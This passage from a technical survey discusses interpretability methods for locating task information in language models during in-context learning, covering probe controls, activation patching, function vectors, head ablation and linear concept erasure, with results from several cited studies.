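A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second could have achieved much of its score by memorising words.

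Later work disputed what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the random task is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best model for it only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. Its own probing method scored 74.48% on them, which would make it the least selective method under that assumption, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise.

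The control also works only because words in the test set have appeared in training. If a task probe's test items are all new, their random labels are unpredictable. Even a very powerful probe should then score at chance on the control, so selectivity equals accuracy minus chance.

High selectivity does not rule out a confound, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats it as a sign that the activations encode the target property. Sahoo and colleagues' probe did significantly better with the true labels than with shuffled ones (p < 0.0002), but the true labels coincided exactly with the datasets, so the probe could have detected dataset format instead of task. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to both format and task, so the comparison cannot show which one the probe detected.

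### Eight colours and ten guesses

Shuffled labels can still reveal a badly chosen measure of success, as they did for Nadaf, whose probe was trained to predict the answer rather than the task. The probe had a hidden layer and took as input activations from zero-shot prompts about the colours of 85 objects. It scored every token in the model's vocabulary, and a prediction counted as correct if the right colour was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

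On objects absent from training, the probe's ten guesses included the correct colour 82% to 88% of the time across six models. A control probe, trained and tested on randomly reassigned colours, scored 88% to 99% and beat the real probe in every model. The task has only about eight colour words, so a probe can list nearly all of them in ten guesses without using the activation. In four models the real probe was correct on 15 of the 17 held-out objects (88.2%), as it would be if it always listed the same colours and two objects had rarer ones. The control probably did better because random reassignment made the rare colours more common in training.

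Nadaf required a selectivity of at least 0.05, and so rightly did not count these results as decoding. But the further conclusion that no decoder could recover the colour is too strong, because in three of the six models the control scored above 0.95, so even a perfect probe would have missed the threshold. A fairer test would have counted only the top guess and compared it with always naming the most common colour. The same method gave a convincing positive result for naming the category a word belongs to. In the base version of Gemma-2, the real probe scored 0.93 on this task and the control 0.20.

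### Task probes and the logit lens

The logit lens looks for the answer as well, but without training anything. It applies the model's own final steps to an intermediate activation:

scores = LayerNorm(h) · W_U + b_U,

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, W_U is its output matrix and b_U is a constant for each token. For *hot → cold, big → small, clean →*, the lens succeeds if *dirty* ranks highly, while a task probe succeeds if it outputs the label "opposites". A new query changes the lens's target but not the probe's. At a layer where the model has inferred the task but not yet found the answer, the probe should succeed and the lens should fail.

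A trained answer probe does not always outperform the lens. For capital cities in the base version of Gemma-2, the lens ranked the right token in its top ten 93% of the time at its best layer, while Nadaf's trained probe scored zero at every layer tested. This is probably because most countries have different capitals, so the capital of a held-out country was rarely, if ever, a label in training, and the probe could not learn to predict it. A task probe avoids this problem because every task appears in its training set.

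### What a weak result means

The capital-city probe failed even though the information was present. A task probe can also perform poorly for several reasons. The most obvious is that the activation contains no information about the task, but this is hard to establish.

The information may be present in a form that no linear probe can decode. If opposites prompts give activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and translation prompts give (1, −1) or (−1, 1), both tasks have their centroid at (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. A probe that multiplied the two numbers would classify every prompt correctly. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) may describe a case like this. It reports that in small models trained on two tasks, copy-first and copy-last, a linear probe at the query separated the tasks well only in the later layers of models trained on an imbalanced curriculum.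 The paper takes the weaker result in the other models as support for its hypothesis that their circuits for the two tasks are entangled. A probe with a hidden layer and its own control would help test that hypothesis.

The information may also lie at another position, or be spread over several positions that each hold too little to identify the task. A probe trained on all these positions together could find it. Finally, the probe may have had too few training examples, which the researcher can check by adding more and seeing whether accuracy rises.

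### What a clean result establishes

If a linear probe clearly beats the baselines at identifying the task from new items in a new format, among tasks that share their vocabulary, then the task information is present at that layer and position. It is also linearly accessible, meaning that one weighted sum of the activations per task is enough to read it. A later component that takes input from that position could compute similar sums.

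Even a perfect probe score does not show that any component uses the task information. The final layer is the clearest example. The vectors it produces at every position but the last cannot affect the answer, because no later attention head reads them. Cheng and Zhang's probe still scored 100% on the last token of the examples at layer 24 of 28, and there is little reason to expect the information to disappear in the few remaining layers. A probe could therefore identify the task perfectly from a final-layer vector that has no effect on the answer.

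## Transplanting task information to test whether it is enough

A probe reads a vector without changing the run that produced it. To test whether the model can use the task information in that vector, researchers copy the vector into a run that lacks the information. If the model then performs the task, the information was sufficient, at least in that run.

### The procedure

Makelov and colleagues explain activation patching with the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on this prompt and stores the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

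For an in-context task, the source run usually has a few-shot prompt, such as *hot → cold, big → small, clean →*, and the target run has a zero-shot prompt, such as *tall →*. Researchers also pick a site, meaning a layer and a position. Most choose the last arrow as the position, because the model predicts the answer from there.

The researcher can overwrite the target's activation *h* with the source's, or add a vector *v* to it:

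h ← h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Overwriting is the special case in which α is 1 and *v* is the source activation minus *h*. It erases whatever the target run had already computed at that site, so later attention heads must fetch the query word again from its own position. Adding keeps the earlier computation, but the sum may be a state that no prompt would produce, especially when α is large.

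The score can be accuracy or the probability of the correct answer. Todd and colleagues used probability to measure the effect of single attention heads. Their target prompts had shuffled answers, as in *hot → small, big → cold, clean →*, so the examples no longer showed a consistent task. They replaced one head's output with its average output on correctly labelled prompts and calculated

causal indirect effect = P(correct answer with the head replaced) − P(correct answer without).

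If the patch raises the probability of *dirty* from 0.05 to 0.35, the head's causal indirect effect on this prompt is 0.30. The model may still not answer *dirty*, since another word could have a probability of 0.40. Averaging this effect over many prompts and tasks gives the head's average indirect effect.

Researchers often try many layers and strengths and report the best result. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so they should choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts and measure accuracy on another.

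Transplant experiments also need controls, because a large enough change to an activation will alter almost any output. Transplanting a vector from an unrelated task tests whether any few-shot prompt would have helped, for instance by getting the model to answer in one word. Adding random noise of the same length tests whether any change of that size would have worked. Shuffling the vector's entries keeps the same values but changes its direction.

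### Overwriting the last token

Hendel and colleagues overwrote the activation at the arrow after the query. They tested seven open models on 18 tasks with one-token answers and used separate development prompts to find the best layer, an intermediate one. On average, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With the query alone, they reached only 10–20%.

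The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Model and task | Query alone | With task vector | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Pythia 12B, next letter | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA 13B, previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA 30B, first item of a list | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

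The past-tense result is very clear evidence of a transplant. The list result doesn't show a transplant, because LLaMA 30B nearly always gave the first item even without the vector. The accuracies with the vector are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 test queries per task, so a difference of 0.02 would be one query.

Hendel and colleagues also inserted vectors into prompts whose examples demonstrated a different task. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector came from prompts for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples showed the last item of a list and the vector came from prompts for the first item, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. They concluded that the model relies mainly on the vector and largely disregards the examples. That conclusion may not hold for an ordinary run. Overwriting the last position also changes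 what later heads attend to in the examples, so the examples could still help when they agree with the vector.

### Adding the outputs of a few heads

Todd and colleagues started with a similar test. They averaged the last-token activation over many antonym prompts and added it at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model then gave the correct antonym for 24.3% of zero-shot prompts.

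To find a more effective vector, they calculated the average indirect effect of all 448 attention heads in GPT-J and kept the top ten. Most of these were in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attended mainly to the answers in the examples. The function vector for a task *t* is the sum of their average outputs on prompts for that task:

v_t = Σ ā_t, summed over the chosen heads.

The heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. The table shows accuracy on six tasks before and after adding the vector about a third of the way through the model.

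| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | Query alone | Query alone, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector recovers. On 34 more tasks, the zero-shot figure was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. The zero-shot columns are the better test because shuffled examples still show what kind of answer is wanted, which is probably why the models did fairly well on them without the vector.

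The antonym vector could override a prompt that called for a synonym. Given "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J produced an antonym within five tokens 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% of the time with it. However, the effect of function vectors varies with the format of the prompt.

The antonym vector *v* can't work by turning a word's vector directly into that of its opposite. If adding *v* to *hot* gave *cold*, and adding it to *cold* gave *hot*, then adding it twice would change nothing, so *v* would have to be zero. The layers after the insertion must therefore compute the opposite, which means the function vector is sufficient only in a model that can already do the task.

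Some function vectors can be combined. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the vector for giving the capital of the first country, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The combined vector should make the model name the capital of the last country. In GPT-J it did so 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from prompts for that task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where the combined vector scored 6% and ten examples scored 45%.

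### What each example contributes

An average over many prompts cannot show how the examples in one prompt produce a function vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, therefore calculated a separate function vector for each prompt. To isolate example *i*, they blocked attention so that the last token could look only at that example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector v_i. They then fitted

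v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n,

with one weight for each example's place in the prompt and the same weights for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma-2-2B, the fitted vectors were close to the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). They also worked when inserted, recovering most of the accuracy that the full vectors produced.

The weights depend on how much attention the heads give each example. Wang and colleagues studied this by mixing clear examples with ambiguous ones. In a past-tense task, *go → went* would be clear, while *put → put* would be ambiguous because it also fits copying. In one experiment, three of the ten examples were clear. In the normal model, those three received 61% of the attention the heads gave to examples. When the examples could not exchange information, they received 32%, close to the 30% they would get if attention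 were spread evenly.

Exchanging information could improve the function vector by changing where the heads look, which depends on their queries and keys (QK), or by changing what they collect, which depends on their values (V). Wang and colleagues took each from a normal run (1) or from a run with the exchange blocked (0), and measured the accuracy F(QK, V) that each combination produced. They credited the attention pattern with its average benefit under the two kinds of values:

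φ_QK = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)].

This was usually larger and more consistently positive than the equivalent figure for values. The vector therefore seems to improve mainly because the heads attend to more informative examples. The experiments used simple word-mapping tasks, so they don't show whether longer reasoning works the same way.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

A successful patch can still mislead researchers about how the model normally works. The risk is greatest when they patch along a single direction instead of replacing a whole activation. For a direction *v* of length 1, the patch is

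h ← h + (v · h_source − v · h)v,

which gives the target the source's value along *v* and leaves everything else alone.

A small network from Makelov and colleagues shows what can go wrong. It copies *x* to its output through the activation (x, 0, x) and the weights (0, 2, 1). If the target input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

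The patch worked perfectly, but it did not touch the third coordinate, through which the network normally sends *x* to the output. The two runs differed along *v* only in the first coordinate, which has no effect on the output. The patch used that difference to change the second coordinate, which is normally dormant, and so produced (3, 2, 1), a vector that no input would produce.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Their test sentences name two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as John gives something to someone. The model correctly continues with "Mary", using information about which name came first. The researchers trained a direction in the MLP of layer 8 so that patching along it would make the model choose the other name. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 0% means the patch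 had no effect, and one above 100% means it typically reversed the preference.

| Patch | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along the part that later computation can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix discards. Replacing the whole MLP activation also had little effect, because the dormant part had about the same value in the source and the target. All three patches worked in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching there, since every earlier contribution to that position has to pass through it.

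Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test of removing the unread part would also reject directions that are plainly correct, and they show this with the third coordinate of the small network. The arithmetic supports them, and the test does no better if the remaining part is rescaled to length 1:

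| Direction | Output after patch | Readable part only | Readable part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the normal pathway | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, the dormant pathway | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the dormant pathway scores higher on the test than the normal one, and with rescaling the test does not distinguish them. This is partly because the network has only one output, so only one direction is readable. In GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions, the test did distinguish the two trained directions.

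Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction had an effect worth explaining. Patching it changed which name the model preferred on only 4.2% of prompts, and they show that a 50% fall in preference can be as small as a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. In this experiment, though, the average preference was about 3.3 logits (the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities), so the patch removed roughly 1.5 logits, which is not negligible. Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Each direction may therefore have learned only to return the source's answer.

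The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found that the residual stream at layer 8 worked well and the MLP hardly worked at all. The dispute matters less for claims about sufficiency than for the claim that the model normally carries the information in the patched location, because a patch through a dormant pathway does produce the behaviour. Hendel and colleagues replaced whole residual-stream activations and trained no direction, so dormant pathways are less likely to affect their results. Function vectors are sums of outputs that heads produce, but adding them at another layer or at high strength could still create an unnatural state.

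### Higher accuracy from the wrong task

A transplant may also improve accuracy by transferring a task other than the one in the examples. Researchers found this with Llama-3.2-3B and posted their results on an online forum in August 2026. Each task was to shift a month forward by a fixed number *k* from 0 to 11, so for *k* = 3 the examples included *March → June* and *November → February*. They used Todd and colleagues' method to extract a vector for each shift, and repeated this with examples drawn from different sets of months.

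For most shifts, the worst set of vectors made the model name the month just before or after the query, whatever the value of *k*. Yet the vectors passed the usual checks. The model could perform the tasks from the examples, vectors from separate halves of the prompts were almost identical, and inserting the vectors improved zero-shot accuracy, with even the worst set raising the average from 0.08 to 0.26.

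The averages did not show this because a neighbouring month is the right answer for *k* = 1 and *k* = 11. Without a vector, the model repeated the query month, which is right only for *k* = 0 and gives an accuracy of 1/12, or 0.08. If a set of vectors led to correct answers only for shifts of 0, 1 and 11, the accuracy would be 3/12, or 0.25.

To separate the two tasks, the researchers used the other nine shifts and calculated

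margin = share of outputs *k* months after the query − share of outputs one month before or after it.

If *k* is 5 and the query is February, an answer of July counts for the intended task, and an answer of January or March counts against it. A margin of 1 means the vector always produces the intended task's answer, and −1 means it always produces a neighbour of the query month.

| Months in the examples | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with examples, hardest shift | Margin |
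|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

When the examples contained fewer distinct months, the model did better on the hardest shift, but the vectors extracted from it were worse. The model was tested on months absent from the examples, so it had learned the shift and was not just copying. The vectors evidently left out much of the information the model was using. None of the 672 settings of layer and strength gave the faulty vectors a positive margin.

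This study covers one model and one family of tasks, and even its best vectors had a margin of only 0.35. Vectors extracted by Hendel and colleagues' method did not steer the model for the middle shifts, so the study can't show whether those vectors have the same fault. But the margin is easy to adapt to other tasks. For an antonym vector, a researcher could subtract the share of synonyms from the share of antonyms.

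### Why a failed transplant proves little

If inserting a vector has no effect, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors worked best in early and middle layers and had almost no effect in late ones, with the sharpest drop in the largest models. A probe may still decode the task from a late layer, but by the time a vector is inserted there, the layers that would have used it to carry out the task have already run.

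The vector may also be inserted at the wrong position. In *tall →*, a vector inserted at *tall* can affect the answer only if an attention head in a later layer carries it to the arrow. Some tasks may require changes at several positions at once.

A researcher may also patch too small a part of the model. Wu and colleagues trained a separate direction for name order in each attention head of layer 8 of GPT-2, and none of these directions ever changed the answer as intended. But a direction trained on the heads' combined output succeeded about 48% of the time. Testing only individual heads would have wrongly suggested that the layer did not carry the information.

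A single vector may be too simple for the task. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, suggest that an inserted task vector acts like one example blended from the originals. In a simplified transformer, a single example (x₁, y₁) leads to the prediction

ŷ = y₁(x₁ · x),

up to a constant. Every prediction is then a multiple of y₁, so the vector can't represent a task whose answers lie in several directions. Dong and colleagues predicted that task vectors would fail on certain one-to-one mappings, and report that they did in real language models. The limit can't apply to every one-to-one mapping, because vectors for antonyms often work. A real model already knows many antonyms and may need only a signal to produce them.

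Finally, the model may not use the patched site in the target run. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models prompts stating which connections existed between points A, B and C. They then changed the activations for one of those facts, for example from "A → C is absent" to "A → C is present". In Gemma-2-9B, this moved the answer by 17.24 logits more when the question was about A → C than when it was about the path through B. A researcher who tried the patch only with the question about the path through B might have concluded that the model did not use the fact.

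### Switching the task with the instruction fixed

Mohapatra and Bassett also transplanted the task. Each prompt listed three numbered facts and asked whether the connection in one of them, either Fact 1 or Fact 2, was present. They averaged the activations for each question and subtracted one average from the other to get a task vector. In the prompts they used for this, the connections in Facts 1 and 2 were both present or both absent, so the two questions had the same answer and the vector should not contain it.

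They added the vector just before layer 12 when the written question was about Fact 1 and subtracted it when the question was about Fact 2. In both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, this switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts differed and left it correct on all 512 where they matched. Random edits of the same size changed none of the 1,024 answers. The prompts used names that were not in the examples used to calculate the vector.

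This is unusually clean evidence that the transplanted information is enough, but it does not show that one small vector holds the task. The written questions differed by a single digit, and the edit covered every position from that digit to the end of the prompt, so it was almost equivalent to rewriting the question partway through the model. The task also came from an instruction, so the result may not carry over to tasks inferred from examples.

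Mohapatra and Bassett then measured how the edit changed later heads' sensitivity to each fact, defined as the average squared difference between a head's output with the fact present and its output with the fact absent. In one late Gemma head, the edit reduced sensitivity to Fact 1 from 16.4 to 0.1 and raised sensitivity to Fact 2 from 0.2 to 16.7, although the prompt still asked about Fact 1. Most other late heads in both models also shifted towards the new fact.

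The edit also changed how components affected one another. Mohapatra and Bassett nudged each of three heads and measured the response in later heads and at a later point in the residual stream. The edit brought the pattern of responses closer to the one produced by asking the other question, reducing the squared distance between them by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen.

When Mohapatra and Bassett restored either of two later heads to its original output and left the edit in place, this reversed only 0.6% to 1.6% of the original shift in the answer's score. The changes above therefore do not mean that any one head controlled the answer.

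## Removing task information to test whether it is needed

A transplanted vector can make a model perform a task even if the model normally has other ways to do so. To test whether the model needs the task information at a particular place, researchers remove that information from a few-shot run and see whether accuracy falls. They use three operations, each of which removes something different.

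| Operation | What the researcher removes | Where the information may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a component | The output of a head, layer or position | In other components |
| Projecting out a direction | One weighted sum of the activation's numbers | In other directions of the same activation |
| Erasing a property | Every direction a linear probe can use to recover it | In non-linear patterns, or at other positions |

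### Choosing a replacement value

Ablating a head means replacing its output, since later layers still need some input. The usual choices are zeros, the head's average output over many prompts (mean ablation), or its output on another prompt chosen at random (resampling). Adding noise at chosen prompt positions is a cruder alternative.

The choice can determine the result. Suppose a head outputs 11 on opposites prompts and 9 on translation prompts. The later layers subtract 10 from this output, then give the opposite if the difference is positive and the translation if it is negative. The table shows what happens on an opposites prompt.

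| Replacement | Value | After subtracting 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 | Opposite |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | Translation |
| Average over both tasks | 10 | 0 | No preference |
| Average over opposites prompts | 11 | 1 | Opposite |
| Resampled from both tasks | 11 or 9 | 1 or −1 | Either, equally often |

Zero ablation removes the constant 10 along with the difference between the tasks, which produces a state that no prompt would. Replacing the state with its average over both tasks removes only the difference. An average over opposites prompts alone still contains the task, and Todd and colleagues built their function vectors from such single-task averages. A mean ablation meant to remove task identity therefore has to average over several tasks.

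### Ablating function-vector heads and induction heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the heads that carry function vectors with induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. After *A B … A*, it attends to *B* and makes the model more likely to repeat *B*. Many researchers had thought induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning.

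Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every attention head for induction on repeated sequences of random tokens. They also scored each head's causal effect on 26 in-context tasks, using Todd and colleagues' method. They then mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with the highest scores, and measured accuracy on 19 other tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. Their findings held when they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of a different head.

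Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. Function-vector and induction heads are hard to separate, however. The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five, but function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing many heads from one group therefore also removes many from the other.

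Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations but spared the top 2% of the other group. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. In the smallest model, removing either group had about the same effect. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't tabulate them, so the ranking of the two groups is clearer than the size of each loss.

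In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and reached a different conclusion from Yin and Steinhardt. Ablating a few induction heads reduced performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, bringing it close to random. On language tasks, the ablated models did little better with examples than without them. The overlap between induction heads and function vector heads could explain the disagreement. Yin and Steinhardt tested only natural-language tasks, so induction heads may still be necessary for abstract patterns.

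Studies also disagree because they measure in-context learning differently. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) used the difference between how well a model predicts the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy. The measure can improve when an ablation damages ordinary prediction, because the earlier text then helps with tokens that the model could previously predict without it.

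A fall in few-shot accuracy also doesn't show which part of the task the model can no longer do. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) distinguishes heads that help a model recognise the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", from heads that help it match each input to the right label. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked around the top 20% for recognising labels, but only around the top 50% for matching inputs to them. Removing these induction heads may therefore impair the model's ability to recognise the possible labels more than its ability to choose the right one.

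### Heads that cancel one another

Ablating a whole group of heads can also hide their effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models prompts with four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. Under one rule, for example, the label was A if the numbers added up to more than 7. The measure of success was

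R = log p(correct label) − log p(other label).

Wang called heads that raised R "writers" and heads that lowered it "cancellers". After assigning these roles on one set of prompts, Wang set the heads' outputs to zero on 500 new prompts. The table shows the average change in R for three of the six combinations of model and rule family.

| Model and rules | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
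|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, comparisons and sums | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-1B, comparisons and sums | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Pythia-1B, divisibility of the sum | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |

In Pythia-410M, removing only the six cancellers raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. A researcher who instead removed all 14 heads at once would see no average change in R and might conclude that the heads did nothing. Chance accuracy is 50%, so the model could barely do the task to begin with. Cancellers may be less important in models that do their task well.

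The replacement value mattered here too. Setting the writers to zero lowered accuracy in all six combinations, but replacing them with their average outputs raised accuracy on the divisibility rules.

### Redundancy and self-repair

An ablation may also leave performance unchanged because the model has another copy of the information. If two heads write the task into the residual stream and later layers can use either copy, removing either head alone has no effect. Removing both would show that the model needs at least one of them.

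Self-repair is different because other components change their outputs in response to the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. It also found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the model's preferred token. This could account for some repair, since the MLPs may subtract less when an ablation has already lowered that score. Self-repair appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so it was not simply a result of training with missing parts.

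*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B, using resampling on a million tokens of text. It compared how much a head's direct contribution to a token's score fell with how much the score itself changed. If the contribution falls by 2 but the score falls by only 0.5, other components have made up 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was incomplete, usually leaving a small but noticeable loss.

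Ablating one head at a time tends to understate how much a model relies on each head. Ablating heads together reduces this problem but can hide opposing effects, as in Wang's experiment, so researchers need to do both.

### Why deleting one direction is not enough

The second operation leaves every component in place and edits the activation. For a probe direction *w* of length 1, the new activation is

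h′ = h − (h · w)w.

After this projection, h′ · w is always zero, so the original probe can no longer recover the task information. But in Jiang's example of an activation (y, y), projecting out w = (1, 0) leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still recover y.

Real activations need not contain an exact copy for this to happen. In the earlier example of an activation (s + n, n), where *s* gives the task and *n* is unrelated to it, the best probe has the direction (1, −1)/√2. Projecting that out gives

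h′ = (s/2 + n, s/2 + n).

The difference between the two numbers is now zero, but each still contains half of *s*. If *n* is small, a new probe can identify the task almost perfectly. The deletion failed because the task changes the activation along (1, 0), which is different from the direction that best reveals the task.

Jiang's refit check is to train a new probe on the edited activations before interpreting any change in behaviour. The study used small networks trained on three state-tracking tasks: whether a string contains an odd number of 1s so far (parity), the running result of a series of permutations, and how many brackets are currently open. In a transformer trained on brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. In a Mamba network (an alternative to the transformer) trained on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 trained networks,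 the refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

Deleting the probe's direction left the task information in the networks, so the resulting changes in accuracy don't show whether they needed it. On brackets, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy, while on parity and permutations, accuracy fell by at most 4.9%. Without checking whether the information was still there, it would have been easy to conclude that the network needed it for brackets but not for the other two tasks.

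Activations may also hardly vary along the deleted direction. In a pretrained Mamba model on parity, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so the 0.02% loss from deleting it doesn't show whether the model needs the task information. Jiang also warns that some software saves a layer's activation after a final rescaling step, while the ablation edits it before that step, so the probe and the ablation apply to different vectors.

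### Erasing a property

To erase a property, researchers can repeat the projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project its directions out of the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Delete all the collected directions while the model runs, and measure its behaviour.

This method is called iterative nullspace projection. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used it to test which grammatical properties BERT, an early language model, relied on to predict words. It compared erasing each property with removing the same number of random directions. The table shows results from BERT's last layer when the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

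| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The start of a phrase was easy to decode, with accuracy above the 59% that always guessing the more common class would have scored. Yet word prediction improved slightly when Elazar and colleagues erased this information. Erasing part of speech made prediction much worse, while removing random directions did much less damage. This is good evidence that BERT's output layer relied on something in the erased part-of-speech directions.

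The result for grammatical relations is weaker evidence than it looks. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing as many random directions did almost as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues gave the erased grammatical relations back to the model and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that the erasure had also removed other useful information.

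Removing other information along with the task can make an unneeded property seem necessary. In the example above, the first projection leaves (s/2 + n, s/2 + n), and the second leaves (0, 0), which removes *n* as well as the task. A model that needed *n* would then fail even if it had never used *s*. Projecting out (1, 0) instead would have given (0, n), removing the task and keeping *n*.

*LEACE* (2023) makes the same criticism of repeated projection, which it says often deletes several dozen dimensions. Its method calculates an erasure directly from covariances, without training a series of probes. Deleting so many dimensions is unnecessary. The average activations for *K* tasks differ along at most *K* − 1 directions, and projecting those out makes the averages equal. Any linear score then has the same average for every task. Because a standard loss such as the softmax probe's is convex,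 replacing the scores with their average cannot increase the average loss. The best linear probe therefore does no better than one that ignores the activation, so erasing the identity of 14 tasks would take at most 13 directions.

Later layers may recover a property even after a complete linear erasure. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech at one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers typically lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, presumably because those layers had recovered part of speech from non-linear traces. *LEACE* therefore erases the property at each layer in turn, fitting each erasure to activations that the earlier ones have already changed.

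### What erasure cost the state-tracking models

Jiang also applied repeated projection to the state-tracking models, and measured

relative loss = (original accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (original accuracy − chance).

A loss of 1 means that the model's performance has fallen to chance. In pretrained Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M models that had been trained further on parity, erasure caused average losses of 0.71 and 0.89, respectively, while erasing random subspaces of the same size caused losses of 0.024 and 0.013. Deleting a single direction had suggested that both models hardly needed the information.

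These erasures were incomplete. Jiang removed at most 256 of the 768 directions, and the probe reached chance before that limit in only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs across parity and brackets. On parity, refitted probes still scored 0.538 for Pythia and 0.635 for Mamba, where chance is 0.5. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia.

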